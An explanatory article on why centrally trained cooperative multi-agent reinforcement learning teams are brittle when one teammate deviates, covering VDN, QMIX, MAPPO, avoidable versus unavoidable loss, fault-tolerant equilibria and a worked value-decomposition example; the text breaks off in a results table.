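# Why centrally trained cooperative policies are brittle to a deviating teammate

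## How cooperative teams are trained and what a deviating teammate costs them

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent can be any program that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as one that controls a vehicle in a fleet, a traffic signal in a city, or a unit in a video-game battle. Developers usually train the whole team together in a simulator and then let each member act on its own. Such teams can score close to the maximum with the partners they trained with but perform very poorly when a single member behaves differently. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) tested a team of five units that won 99.8% of its battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. When they made one unit choose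 its actions at random, the team won 3.4% of its battles.

The other four units still followed the policies that had won almost every battle. Some of the drop was inevitable, since four useful units are weaker than five. Any further loss came from how the four behaved once the fifth stopped doing its job, and that loss is the brittleness that needs explaining.

### Learning for a shared reward

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards rather than being told which action is right. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards over time, often with later rewards discounted. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into a probability for each action. Many methods also learn a *value function*, which estimates the return to expect from a situation. A value function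 that gives a separate estimate for each available action is called an action-value function, or Q-function. An agent with an accurate Q-function can act well by always picking the action with the highest value.

For teams, the standard model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it, the model consists of

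- a set of agents, and a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- the probabilities with which the agents' combined actions lead from one state to the next;
- one reward function for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of each observation;
- a time limit or a discount factor.

At every step, all agents choose actions simultaneously, the state changes, each agent receives its own partial observation, and the team receives a single reward. The shared reward makes the problem cooperative. The problem is also decentralized, because each agent's choice may depend only on its own history of observations and actions.

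An agent never observes a teammate's policy, only its effects, and sometimes not even those. The return depends on all the agents' policies together, so agent 1's policy can't be evaluated without specifying its teammates.

The model is also very hard to solve exactly. Amato gives the worst-case complexity as essentially doubly exponential, compared with polynomial time for a single agent that sees the full state. A central controller could pick every agent's action instead, but five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and the controller would need constant communication with all of them. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, tried such a controller on simple two-player tasks and found a further problem, which they called the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent had learned something useful, the other's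 exploration mostly hurt the team's reward, so the other learned to do nothing.

### Training together, acting apart

The usual compromise is centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), in which agents train with access to shared information, then each acts only on its own observations. Amato says the idea is vague and that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined it. He applies the term to any method that trains with information or coordination that will be unavailable during execution, such as the other agents' policies or shared network weights. Simulators make this easy because the training algorithm can read their full state. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes CTDE as the dominant coordination model in current research and applications, and lists swarm robotics, autonomous vehicles and multi-drone systems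 as natural uses.

Four methods recur in the experiments on deviating teammates. One is value-decomposition networks (VDN), from Sunehag and colleagues, which gives each agent its own Q-function over its own history. In training, the algorithm adds the values of the agents' chosen actions and fits the sum to the team's return, so every agent learns from a single team reward. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own Q-function, which gives the same joint action as maximizing the sum centrally.

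QMIX (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaces the sum with a small neural network that mixes the agents' values into one team value. The full state of the simulator sets the network's weights, none of which may be negative. The team value therefore never falls when one agent's value rises, and the agents' individually best actions together form the team's best joint action. This requirement is known as Individual-Global-Max (IGM). Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment.

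MADDPG is instead an actor-critic method, in which an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* estimates how good they were. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave each agent a critic that receives every agent's observations and actions, and an actor that receives only that agent's own observations. They did this to make training more stable. An agent's environment seems to change as its teammates learn, but when the critic receives everyone's actions, the same inputs lead to the same distribution of outcomes. After training, the agents use only their actors.

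MAPPO extends proximal policy optimization (PPO), a single-agent method that limits how far each update can move the policy, to teams. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) give MAPPO's value function global information. The value function only reduces noise in the training signal, so the agents again need no central component at execution. When the agents are alike, Yu and colleagues also use parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network weights.

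These methods centralize information about the current team, and none of them, in its basic form, brings in a different teammate. Amato states explicitly that a centralized critic estimates the value of the current set of decentralized policies, so an agent that learns from such a critic learns what works with those partners. However, the partners do vary somewhat during training, because they explore and because their early policies are poor. Lowe and colleagues also warned, already when they introduced MADDPG, that agents can overfit to their competitors' behavior, and to counter this they trained several sub-policies per agent and drew one at random each episode.

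The alternative to CTDE is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Independent Q-learning does this with Q-functions, and independent PPO (IPPO) is MAPPO without the global input. In theory, this should work poorly, because an independent learner cannot tell a teammate's exploration from randomness in the world. The usual convergence guarantees also do not hold, since the environment changes as teammates learn.

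In practice, the performance gap between joint and independent learning is often small. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that IPPO matched or beat the leading joint-learning methods on that benchmark. Yu and colleagues got very similar results from MAPPO and IPPO on most StarCraft maps. Their largest gap came on a map with 27 allied units, where one version of MAPPO won 94% of games and IPPO won 70%. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) showed theoretically that a centralized critic is not strictly better than decentralized ones.

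This makes independent learning a useful comparison, because independent learners also train with only one set of partners. If they are just as brittle, central information is unlikely to be the main cause. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) offers a little evidence that they may be less brittle. In a task with drones and observers, IPPO agents averaged 125 points with their own partners and 129 when an agent trained with a different algorithm replaced one of those partners. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that training with teammates whose behavior keeps changing stops an agent from settling on habits that only one partner understands. The evidence is weak because the standard deviations were larger than the means, there was only one environment, and the comparison included no team with a centralized critic.

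### Three kinds of deviating teammate

A deviating teammate is any team member who behaves differently, for whatever reason, from the partner the others trained with. The reason matters a great deal when interpreting a bad score. Experiments use three kinds of deviating teammate.

**A competent partner from another training run** can do the task but may do it differently, for instance because its own team settled on a different convention. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) defines a teammate as competent if the pair it forms with its *best response* earns at least some threshold $K$. The best response is the policy that earns the most given what that teammate does.

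The assumption that the stranger would do well with *someone* is weaker than it looks, because the threshold applies from the start of the task. A teammate could behave perfectly in every situation its own best response leads to and still ruin the task in situations that other partners lead to. Wang and colleagues call this sabotage, and they show that training teammates to expose an agent's weaknesses still gives them an incentive to do it, even with a threshold on competence from the start.

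How well an agent works with an unfamiliar partner also depends on how differently that partner was trained. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that most work tests agents by pairing them with agents from separate runs of the *same* algorithm. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with hidden information, the paper found that a method that does very well on that test did poorly with partners trained by other algorithms.

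Models of a faulty or random teammate assume that its deviation takes no account of the team, so it doesn't help but doesn't look for weak points either. The severity of the deviation can be adjusted. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) replace an agent's policy $\pi$ with the mixture $\epsilon\hat\pi + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the disturbed behavior. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.2 when they disturb one agent and to 0.1 when they disturb all of them. The random StarCraft unit of Lin and colleagues corresponds to $\epsilon = 1$, a far harsher test. Uniformly random actions are convenient to use, but a real fault, such as a stuck steering motor, may well produce the same wrong action every time, which is easier for teammates to predict.

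Lin and colleagues froze the policies of four units and used reinforcement learning to train the fifth to minimize the team's reward, treating its former teammates as part of the environment. This method relies on two strong assumptions, that the attacker can play against the team as often as it needs to and that the team does not change in the meantime. The result is close to a worst case for those four policies. It is little evidence of how often a failure this bad would happen by accident.

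Results for one kind of deviator do not necessarily hold for another. Across more than 82,000 experiments, Li and colleagues found that robustness to disturbed actions did not carry over to disturbed observations, and that policies that withstood small disturbances to all agents could fail under a larger disturbance to just one.

### Splitting the loss in two

A team that scores badly with a deviating teammate may have reacted badly, or it may have had no good reaction available. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the team's score with the score the best response would have achieved, because the raw score alone is not enough.

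Write $\pi$ for the policies of the agents that stay, $\mu$ for the partner they trained with, $\delta$ for the deviator, and $J$ for the team's expected return. Then

$$J(\pi,\mu)-J(\pi,\delta)=\big[J(\pi,\mu)-\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\delta)\big]+\big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\delta)-J(\pi,\delta)\big].$$

The left side is the total loss. The first bracket, the *unavoidable loss*, is the team's return with its trained partner minus the best return anyone could get with the deviator. The second bracket, the *avoidable loss*, is that best return minus the return the team actually got. Wang and colleagues call the same quantity cooperative regret.

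A small invented game illustrates the split. Two agents choose at the same time. Agent 1 either joins a common effort or works alone, and agent 2 either joins or does not. The team's return is:

| | Agent 2 joins | Agent 2 does not join |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 joins** | 10 | −10 |
| **Agent 1 works alone** | 4 | 4 |

Training leads both agents to join, for a return of 10. If agent 2 then stops joining while agent 1 continues, the return falls to −10, a loss of 20. Agent 1's best response to a partner that does not join is to work alone for a return of 4, so 6 of the 20 is unavoidable. The other 14 is lost only because agent 1 keeps joining.

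The avoidable loss can never be negative, but the unavoidable loss can be if the new partner is better than the old one. Suppose the same two agents had instead learned a solution in which agent 1 works alone and agent 2 stays out, for a return of 4. If agent 2 is replaced by a partner that joins, agent 1 still works alone and the team still gets 4, so the total loss is zero and the team looks robust. But the best response would have earned 10, so an unavoidable loss of −6 cancels an avoidable loss of 6. An unchanged score after a partner swap therefore does not show that the remaining agents responded well.

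The split also shows why tests with the three kinds of deviator measure different things. With a competent partner, the unavoidable loss can be at most $J(\pi,\mu)-K$, so when the threshold $K$ is high, a large drop must be mostly avoidable. A random unit in a five-unit team may cause a large loss whatever the others do. Lin and colleagues train a hostile unit to maximize the *total* loss, whether or not the rest of the team could have avoided it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, train teammates to maximize the regret, which favors partners with whom the agent could have done much better.

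Measuring the avoidable and unavoidable parts of the loss requires a best response to the deviating teammate. Nobody can compute an exact one in a game like StarCraft, so researchers train an approximation. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for coordination with unfamiliar partners, scores agents by Best Response Proximity, which compares an agent's performance with that of an approximate best response to the same partner. It uses this measure because average returns give no standard of comparison and ignore that some partners are harder to work with than others. If the approximation falls short of the true best response, the estimate of the avoidable loss will be too small and that of the unavoidable loss too large. In teams of more than two, the best response may require all the remaining agents to change together, in which case a benchmark that lets only one of them change will underestimate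 the avoidable loss.

A different problem has the opposite effect. The best response is chosen with the partner known from the start, whereas real teammates have to find out who their partner is. Wang and colleagues give an example in which two agents each grab one of two objects at the same instant and succeed only if they grab different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. Each has a best response that always succeeds, but no single policy always succeeds with both, and an agent that flips a coin fails half the time with either. The formula treats that loss as avoidable, even though no amount of better training would avoid it.

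The joining game has the same feature. If agent 1 believes that its partner will fail to join with probability $p$, joining has an expected return of $10-20p$ and working alone returns 4, so joining is better when $p$ is below 0.3. An agent whose partner has always joined is therefore right to join again, even though it will get 14 less than it would have by working alone if the partner stops. The avoidable loss, which is measured against the best response, is thus an upper limit on what any real teammate could have saved.

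How generous this is depends on how long the team plays. Suppose the joining game runs for ten rounds, agent 1 learns the result of each round, and agent 2 refuses to join from the start. Agent 1's best response earns 40. If agent 1 joins once and then works alone, it earns 26, an avoidable loss of 14. If it joins every round, it earns −100, an avoidable loss of 140. At most 14 of those 140 can result from not knowing who the partner was.

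Trained agents can be much closer to the stubborn agent than to the quick one. Nekoei and colleagues measured adaptation regret in Hanabi, which is the gap between an agent's score and the best-response score, summed over the period in which the agent retrains with a new partner. All the leading methods needed millions of interactions to adapt well, and they adapted by updating the network's weights. An agent whose weights are frozen at deployment must already have the right reaction in its policy. If agent 1's partner joined in every round of training, agent 1 has never had to respond to a partner that didn't.

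## Theory: why the best joint policy promises nothing once someone deviates

Game theory does not guarantee that an agent that has never met an uncooperative partner will respond well to one, even if training finds the joint policy with the highest possible return. The agent could still respond well by luck, or because the right response resembles something it has practiced.

### A ceiling where protection needs a floor

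A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In a team with a shared reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could gain by changing its policy, the whole team would gain, so the joint policy would not have been the best. With $\pi$ again for the policies of the agents that stay, $\mu$ for the partner they trained with and $\delta$ for a deviator, this means that

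$$J(\pi,\delta)\le J(\pi,\mu)\quad\text{for every }\delta.$$

The inequality shows that no deviator can achieve a higher return than the trained partner, but it does not limit how much lower the return can be. Protection would require a lower bound on the return with a deviator.

Equilibria are often thought to be safer than this, partly because of two-player zero-sum games such as two-player poker. In these games, one player's loss is the other's gain, so if you play your equilibrium strategy, an opponent who deviates can't lower your expected payoff below its equilibrium value and may raise it. This protection disappears when players share a reward, because a deviator's mistakes then lower everyone's payoff.

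Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, illustrates the problem with a group of agents at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is a Nash equilibrium that gives every agent the highest payoff in the game, and no coalition can gain by leaving together. But if even one agent leaves, the payoff for all who stay drops from 2 to 0.

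If the shared return is the sum of the agents' payoffs, ten agents who all stay earn 20. If one leaves and the other nine stay, the total is 1, but if the nine had left as well, it would have been 10. So 10 of the 19 lost points are unavoidable once one agent leaves, and the other 9 are lost because the rest stay.

### Equilibria that do protect against deviators

Computer scientists and economists have defined stricter kinds of equilibrium for systems with faulty members. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) studied *k-resilient* equilibria, in which no member of a coalition of up to $k$ agents can gain even if the whole coalition deviates. Because resilience concerns only the deviators' gains, they also defined *t-immunity*, which means that no agent that sticks to its strategy is worse off when up to $t$ others deviate in any way. A strategy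 combination with both properties is *(k,t)-robust*. A Nash equilibrium is the (1,0)-robust case, with no immunity to deviators. Halpern notes that for any other values of $k$ and $t$, a robust equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist.

Immunity is an extreme demand on a team that already plays its best joint policy. Because the policy is optimal, a deviation cannot raise the return above $J(\pi,\mu)$, and 1-immunity requires that it not lower the return either. The return must therefore stay exactly the same whatever any one member does. The StarCraft team of Lin and colleagues could meet this condition only if it won as often with one of its five units doing its worst as with all five cooperating.

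Very large groups may be more resilient to a deviating member. *Fault tolerance in large games* proves that some classes of games with many players are inherently resilient to irrational behavior, although this guarantee does not hold for games in general. In a fleet of a thousand vehicles, one deviating vehicle may have little effect however the others respond. Most teams in experiments on deviating teammates are far smaller.

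Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, asked for something closer to an absence of brittleness. In a *k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium*, each agent's action is a best response as long as at most $k$ other agents are faulty, regardless of who they are and what they do. Written with payoffs $u_i$, an action profile $a^*$ qualifies if

$$u_i(a_i^*,\,a^*_{\text{rest}},\,a_M)\ \ge\ u_i(a_i,\,a^*_{\text{rest}},\,a_M)$$

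for every agent $i$, every alternative action $a_i$, every group $M$ of at most $k$ other agents, and every combination of actions $a_M$ by that group. The faulty agents may be mistaken or malicious. With $k=0$ the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. With $k=n-1$, where $n$ is the number of agents, each agent's action must be *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is at least as good as any alternative no matter what everyone else does.

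If the "actions" are whole policies, each policy in a two-agent team at a 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium is a best response to every possible partner, so the team's avoidable loss is zero with any deviator. In larger teams the condition is weaker, because it only covers changes by one remaining agent at a time, and the best response to a deviator may require several agents to change together.

Such equilibria are rare in tasks that require coordination, because the best action usually depends on what the partner does. The joining game has none, even though training reaches the game's highest possible return.

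In a game with several moves, a Nash equilibrium can prescribe senseless behavior in parts of the game that play never reaches. Selten's earlier remedy, *subgame perfection*, requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including the unreached ones. This did not remove all the difficulties, so *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1974) proposed a stricter condition, now known as *trembling-hand perfection*. It uses games in which an agent has a small chance, at every decision, of taking any available action by mistake, so that play reaches every part of the game with some probability. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the chance of mistakes shrinks to zero.

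This condition is much easier to satisfy. Selten proved that every finite game in which players forget nothing they knew has at least one perfect equilibrium. Unlike Nash equilibrium, perfect equilibrium also requires a sensible reply to an unexpected mistake.

But the mistakes that trembling-hand perfection covers are a poor model of a broken teammate. They become vanishingly rare, so agents have no reason to hedge against them, and joining in the joining game easily passes the test. They are also independent across decisions, so an agent that has just made a mistake is expected to act correctly at its next move, whereas a StarCraft unit acting at random keeps making them. Halpern lists trembling-hand perfection among the refinements that don't solve the problem of faulty or unexpected behavior.

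### Why training leaves off-path behavior open

An *off-path state* is a situation that never or almost never arises while every agent follows its trained policy. What the agents would do there has no effect on the return they train for. Ignoring discounting, the return can be written as a sum over states,

$$J(\pi,\mu)=\sum_s n(s)\,\bar r(s),$$

where $n(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ in an episode and $\bar r(s)$ is the average reward the agents collect per visit. If $n(s)$ is zero, the term vanishes whatever the agents would do in $s$. Two joint policies that agree everywhere the team goes and differ everywhere else have the same return, so maximizing the return can't favor the better one.

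The learning rules have the same limitation, because their updates contain no term for states that never came up in training. Policy-gradient methods such as MAPPO adjust the policy using the states the team visited, in proportion to how often it visited them. VDN and QMIX fit their values to transitions that occurred in training.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove the corresponding statement for learners that copy an expert. If two joint policies produce the same frequencies of states and actions, they must be identical in every state they visit. The frequencies do not constrain the policy in any other state.

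In practice agents explore, and their random actions work somewhat like Selten's trembles. They bring the team into states one or two mistakes away from its usual path, so the agents can learn to recover from those states. Long runs of mistakes are much rarer. If a partner takes a random action with probability 0.05 at each step, the chance of twenty random actions in a row is about $10^{-26}$, while a partner that has become permanently random produces such a run every time. Exploration is often much heavier early in training, but later updates made with a competent partner may erase what the agents learned then about a random one.

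### A perfect copy that fails off the path

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much harm unconstrained behavior in off-path states can do, though in a setting that differs from a shared-reward team in important ways. A mediator, such as a navigation app, privately recommends an action to each agent. The agents are self-interested and may ignore the advice. The mediator doesn't know their rewards and learns what to recommend from an expert mediator's demonstrations.

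Tang and colleagues compare two ways to measure how well the learner has copied the expert. The *value gap* is the most that any agent would gain if all agents obeyed the expert's recommendations instead of the learner's. *Regret* is the most that any agent could gain by deviating while the others obey, and the *regret gap* is the learner's regret minus the expert's.

Let $L$ stand for the learner, $E$ for the expert and $\phi$ for a deviation by agent $i$. Agent $i$'s gain from deviating under the learner splits into three terms:

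$$J_i(L,\phi)-J_i(L)=\underbrace{[J_i(L,\phi)-J_i(E,\phi)]}_{\text{I}}+\underbrace{[J_i(E,\phi)-J_i(E)]}_{\text{II}}+\underbrace{[J_i(E)-J_i(L)]}_{\text{III}}.$$

Term III is the copying error when everyone obeys, and good imitation drives it to zero. Term II is what the agent would gain by deviating under the expert, which the learner can't influence. Term I compares the learner and the expert under the *same deviation*. A small Term III doesn't guarantee a small Term I, because the deviation can take the group into states that the demonstrations don't contain.

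Their Theorem 4.3 shows that the regret gap can grow in proportion to the horizon $H$, the number of steps in the game, even when the learner exactly reproduces the expert's frequency of every state and joint action.

The game has two agents with three actions each, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. At the start, expert and learner both recommend $a_1$ to both agents. Following this recommendation leads to a chain of states with zero reward, where expert and learner also agree. If agent 1 plays $a_2$ instead, the game moves to a state $s_1$ that is not in any demonstration. The expert would recommend $a_3$ to both agents there, but the learner, which has no data for $s_1$, recommends $a_1$ to both. Agent 1 then plays $a_2$ again while agent 2 follows the recommendation and plays $a_1$, which leads to a different chain that gives a reward of 1 per step for $H-2$ steps. Under the expert, agent 2 would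 have played $a_3$ and the game would not have reached this chain. Agent 1 therefore gains nothing by deviating under the expert, but gains $H-2$ by deviating under the learner.

Both agents receive the same reward in the example, so agent 1's deviation helps the team, and the expert's advice in $s_1$ keeps the team from a reward it could have had. This means the expert was not playing the best joint policy. If it had been, no deviation could have raised the shared return, and both the expert and the learner would have had zero regret. Theorem 4.3 therefore does not carry over to a shared-reward team that already plays its best joint policy.

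Term I does carry over, with its sign reversed. Let $L$ be a trained team and $E$ an ideal team that behaves identically on the usual path but responds as well as possible once a deviation becomes visible. Term III is then zero. The negative of Term II is the loss the deviator causes even for $E$, and the negative of Term I is the further loss from $L$ responding worse than $E$.

These two losses are close to the unavoidable and avoidable losses, but the comparison is somewhat fairer to the trained team because the ideal team also has to find out that its partner has changed. The loss from not knowing the partner therefore falls under Term II and no longer counts as avoidable.

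With different rewards, the example shows brittleness. Suppose the usual chain gives a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps. If agent 1 deviates at the start, agent 2 can choose between a chain that gives 0.9 per step and one that gives nothing, whatever agent 1 does afterwards. Two policies for agent 2 that differ only in this choice both earn 100 in training, but with the deviator one earns 90 and the other 0. The unavoidable loss is 10, and the worse policy loses another 90 that it could have avoided. Both losses grow in proportion to the length of the chain.

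Tang and colleagues' mediator cannot learn what the expert would have recommended in $s_1$. Agents that train in a simulator with a known reward, however, could be put into $s_1$ and try both chains. They lack that experience because of how training is set up.

Tang and colleagues recover a guarantee if the expert visits every state with a frequency of at least $\beta$. The regret gap of simple copying is then at most on the order of $\epsilon uH/\beta$, where $\epsilon$ is the average copying error, $u$ bounds how much the expert can lose from a single step, and $H$ is the horizon. This bound is weak when $\beta$ is small, because an average error of one in a thousand is compatible with always choosing wrongly in a state that makes up a thousandth of the demonstrations. Tang and colleagues note that $1/\beta$ can grow exponentially with the horizon, so it isn't enough for exploration to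 give every state some chance of a visit.

### Which experience would be enough

Research on offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more, describes more precisely what the data must contain. A single agent can learn a near-optimal policy if the dataset covers that policy, meaning that every state and action the policy produces has some chance of appearing in the data. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows that the equivalent condition isn't enough to find a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, where the players' interests are opposed, even with finitely many states and actions.

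The proof needs only a game with one move. The row player wants a high number and the column player a low one:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 or 1 (never in the data) | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$ if the missing number is 0 and $(a_2,b_2)$ if it is 1. The dataset covers both cells, but more data of the same kind would not determine which is the equilibrium. Any algorithm must therefore end up at least 0.25 from equilibrium in one of the two games, measured by the total the players could gain by switching to best responses.

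Cui and Du prove that a condition they call *unilateral concentration* is enough to learn an equilibrium, and that no weaker coverage condition is. It requires the data to cover everything that can happen when one player follows the equilibrium strategy and the other does anything.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar result for imitation. In Tang and colleagues' game, a learner that knew how actions change the state could steer the group back to states the expert visits. Freihaut and colleagues therefore constructed a zero-sum game in which this knowledge does not help, and no algorithm that only watches the expert can find an equilibrium, even from unlimited demonstrations. They explain that an equilibrium protects only against deviations by one player, so the expert may never visit states that can be reached only if both players deviate.

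To find the best joint policy for a shared-reward team, an algorithm can treat the team as a single agent that picks joint actions, and covering that policy alone can be enough. Learning to respond to a deviator requires more than unilateral coverage, which includes the trained agents' usual behavior with a deviating partner but not necessarily their alternatives. In the joining game, unilateral deviations from joint joining leave out the cell where agent 1 works alone and agent 2 stays out, even though working alone is agent 1's best response when agent 2 stays out. This omission does no harm in a zero-sum game, because the equilibrium strategy already guarantees its player the equilibrium value. Cooperative agents, however, have to practice changing their own behavior when a partner deviates.

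### Whether generalization fills the gap

The arguments so far treat a policy as a table with a separate entry for every state. A neural network uses the same weights in all states, so training on the visited states also changes what it does in the others, and it might well behave sensibly there. The theorems show that a policy with a perfect training score can be terrible in unvisited states, but not how often this happens with trained networks.

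*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) gives a partial answer for linear controllers trained from a few starting states that do not fully determine the best controller. Good performance from those states implies nothing by itself about performance from unseen ones. However, the controller that policy gradient finds is not arbitrary. How well it performs from unseen states depends on how much the system explores when it starts from the training states. If something similar holds for teams, partners that always cooperate are poor preparation, because they keep the team in a narrow set of situations. Extending the result from a linear system with one controller to teams is a large step, though.

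*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes three groups of states: those an agent visits under its own policy, those it could reach only under some other policy, and those it could not reach at all. It compares performance in the second group to interpolation and in the third to extrapolation, which is usually harder. A deviating teammate mostly produces states in the second group, which the task's rules allow and only the trained policies avoid, so there is some reason for optimism.

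Direct tests are less encouraging. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) placed trained agents in the middle of runs by other agents that had learned the same task independently. In Humanoid, which simulates a human-like body, an agent trained with PPO failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of tests that began from the other agents' states. Those agents were also well trained, and the test was meant to use states from which success was still possible, so most of these failures were probably avoidable. Lan and colleagues studied single agents, so the failures did not involve teammates or conventions. Their result shows that a policy can rarely fail in the states it normally reaches and still fail often in states that other competent policies routinely reach.

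Teams face another difficulty because a good response to a deviator may be the opposite of what worked in a very similar situation. A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so if a teammate that has stopped helping looks much like one that is about to help, the network will probably choose the action it learned with the helpful one. This tendency is an advantage in tasks where the right action doesn't depend on the teammate.

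## What value decomposition learns about teammates

An agent trained with VDN or QMIX learns values for its own actions and has no explicit model of its teammates. But training fits those values to returns that also depend on the teammates' actions, so the values come to reflect how the teammates behaved during training. For VDN, the simplest method, one can calculate this effect exactly.

### From one team value to separate choices

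Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave the IGM requirement its formal definition. Let $Q_{tot}(h,a)$ be the team's value for the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ after the agents' histories $h=(h_1,\dots,h_n)$. The agents' own Q-functions satisfy IGM if

$$\arg\max_a Q_{tot}(h,a)=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

The left side is what a central controller would choose, and the right side is what the agents choose separately. The condition concerns only the best joint action and doesn't require the agents' choices to be good when one of them deviates from it.

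VDN and QMIX guarantee IGM by restricting the form of the team value:

$$\text{VDN: } Q_{tot}=\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)\qquad\qquad \text{QMIX: } Q_{tot}=f_s(Q_1,\dots,Q_n),\quad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0.$$

Here $f_s$ is QMIX's mixing network in state $s$. Both restrictions are stronger than IGM requires.

### An average over what the partners did

Take a single state and suppose that the agents chose their actions independently in the training data, with agent $i$ taking action $a_i$ with probability $p_i(a_i)$. Each joint action has a target $y(a)$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. VDN looks for the individual values that minimize the average squared error,

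$$\sum_a p(a)\Big(y(a)-\sum_j Q_j(a_j)\Big)^2 .$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $Q_i(a_i)$ is zero. This means that the errors on all samples where agent $i$ took $a_i$ must average to zero. Writing $a_{-i}$ for the other agents' actions and solving for $Q_i(a_i)$ gives

$$Q_i(a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[y(a_i,a_{-i})\big]-\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{E}\big[Q_j(a_j)\big].$$

The first term is the average target when agent $i$ takes $a_i$ and the others do what they did in the data. The second term doesn't depend on $a_i$, because the others chose independently of it.

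Averaging both sides over $a_i$ shows that the agents' average values must sum to the overall average target $\bar y$. If they split it evenly, each agent's average value is $\bar y/n$, and the formula becomes

$$Q_i(a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[y(a_i,a_{-i})\big]-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar y .$$

An uneven split only moves a constant from one agent's values to another's, which changes nobody's choice.

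This formula is a simplified form of Theorem 1 in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020). In the general version, agents may have different observations, and the average runs over everything the teammates saw and did in the data when agent $i$ had its current observation. The theorem assumes that the agents chose their actions independently, that every joint action had some chance of occurring, and that each agent's observation reveals the underlying state. StarCraft units with a limited field of view don't meet the last condition, and a replay buffer that mixes old and new policies doesn't quite meet the first. In such cases, the formula is only a rough guide to what VDN learns.

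The formula predicts the behavior of trained networks fairly well in one small test. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), the extended version of the QMIX paper, describes a game in which agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables. The first table gives the team 7 for every joint action. In the second, each agent chooses A or B, and the team gets 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. All actions in training were random. With a random partner, B yields 4.5 on average, and the whole second table averages 2.5, so the formula puts the value of both choosing B at $4.5+4.5-2.5=6.5$. The trained VDN network estimated it at 6.51. Since that is less than 7, VDN chose the first table and missed the 8. QMIX learned the correct value and chose the second table.

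### The joining game, fitted

The same calculation works for the joining game, in which joint joining pays 10, joining without agent 2 pays −10 and working alone always pays 4. Suppose that both agents have nearly finished learning and each joins 95% of the time, independently. Agent 1's averages are

$$\text{join: } 0.95\times 10+0.05\times(-10)=9,\qquad \text{work alone: } 4 .$$

Agent 2's averages are $0.95\times10+0.05\times4=9.7$ for joining and $0.95\times(-10)+0.05\times4=-9.3$ for staying out. The overall average is $0.95\times9+0.05\times4=8.75$. Each of the two agents subtracts half of this from its averages, so the fitted team value of a joint action is the sum of the two agents' averages minus 8.75. If both agents join, this is $9+9.7-8.75=9.95$.

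| | Share of the data | True return | VDN fit | Best QMIX fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both join** | 90.25% | 10 | 9.95 | 10 |
| **Agent 1 works alone, agent 2 joins** | 4.75% | 4 | 4.95 | 4 |
| **Agent 1 joins, agent 2 does not** | 4.75% | −10 | −9.05 | −9.3 |
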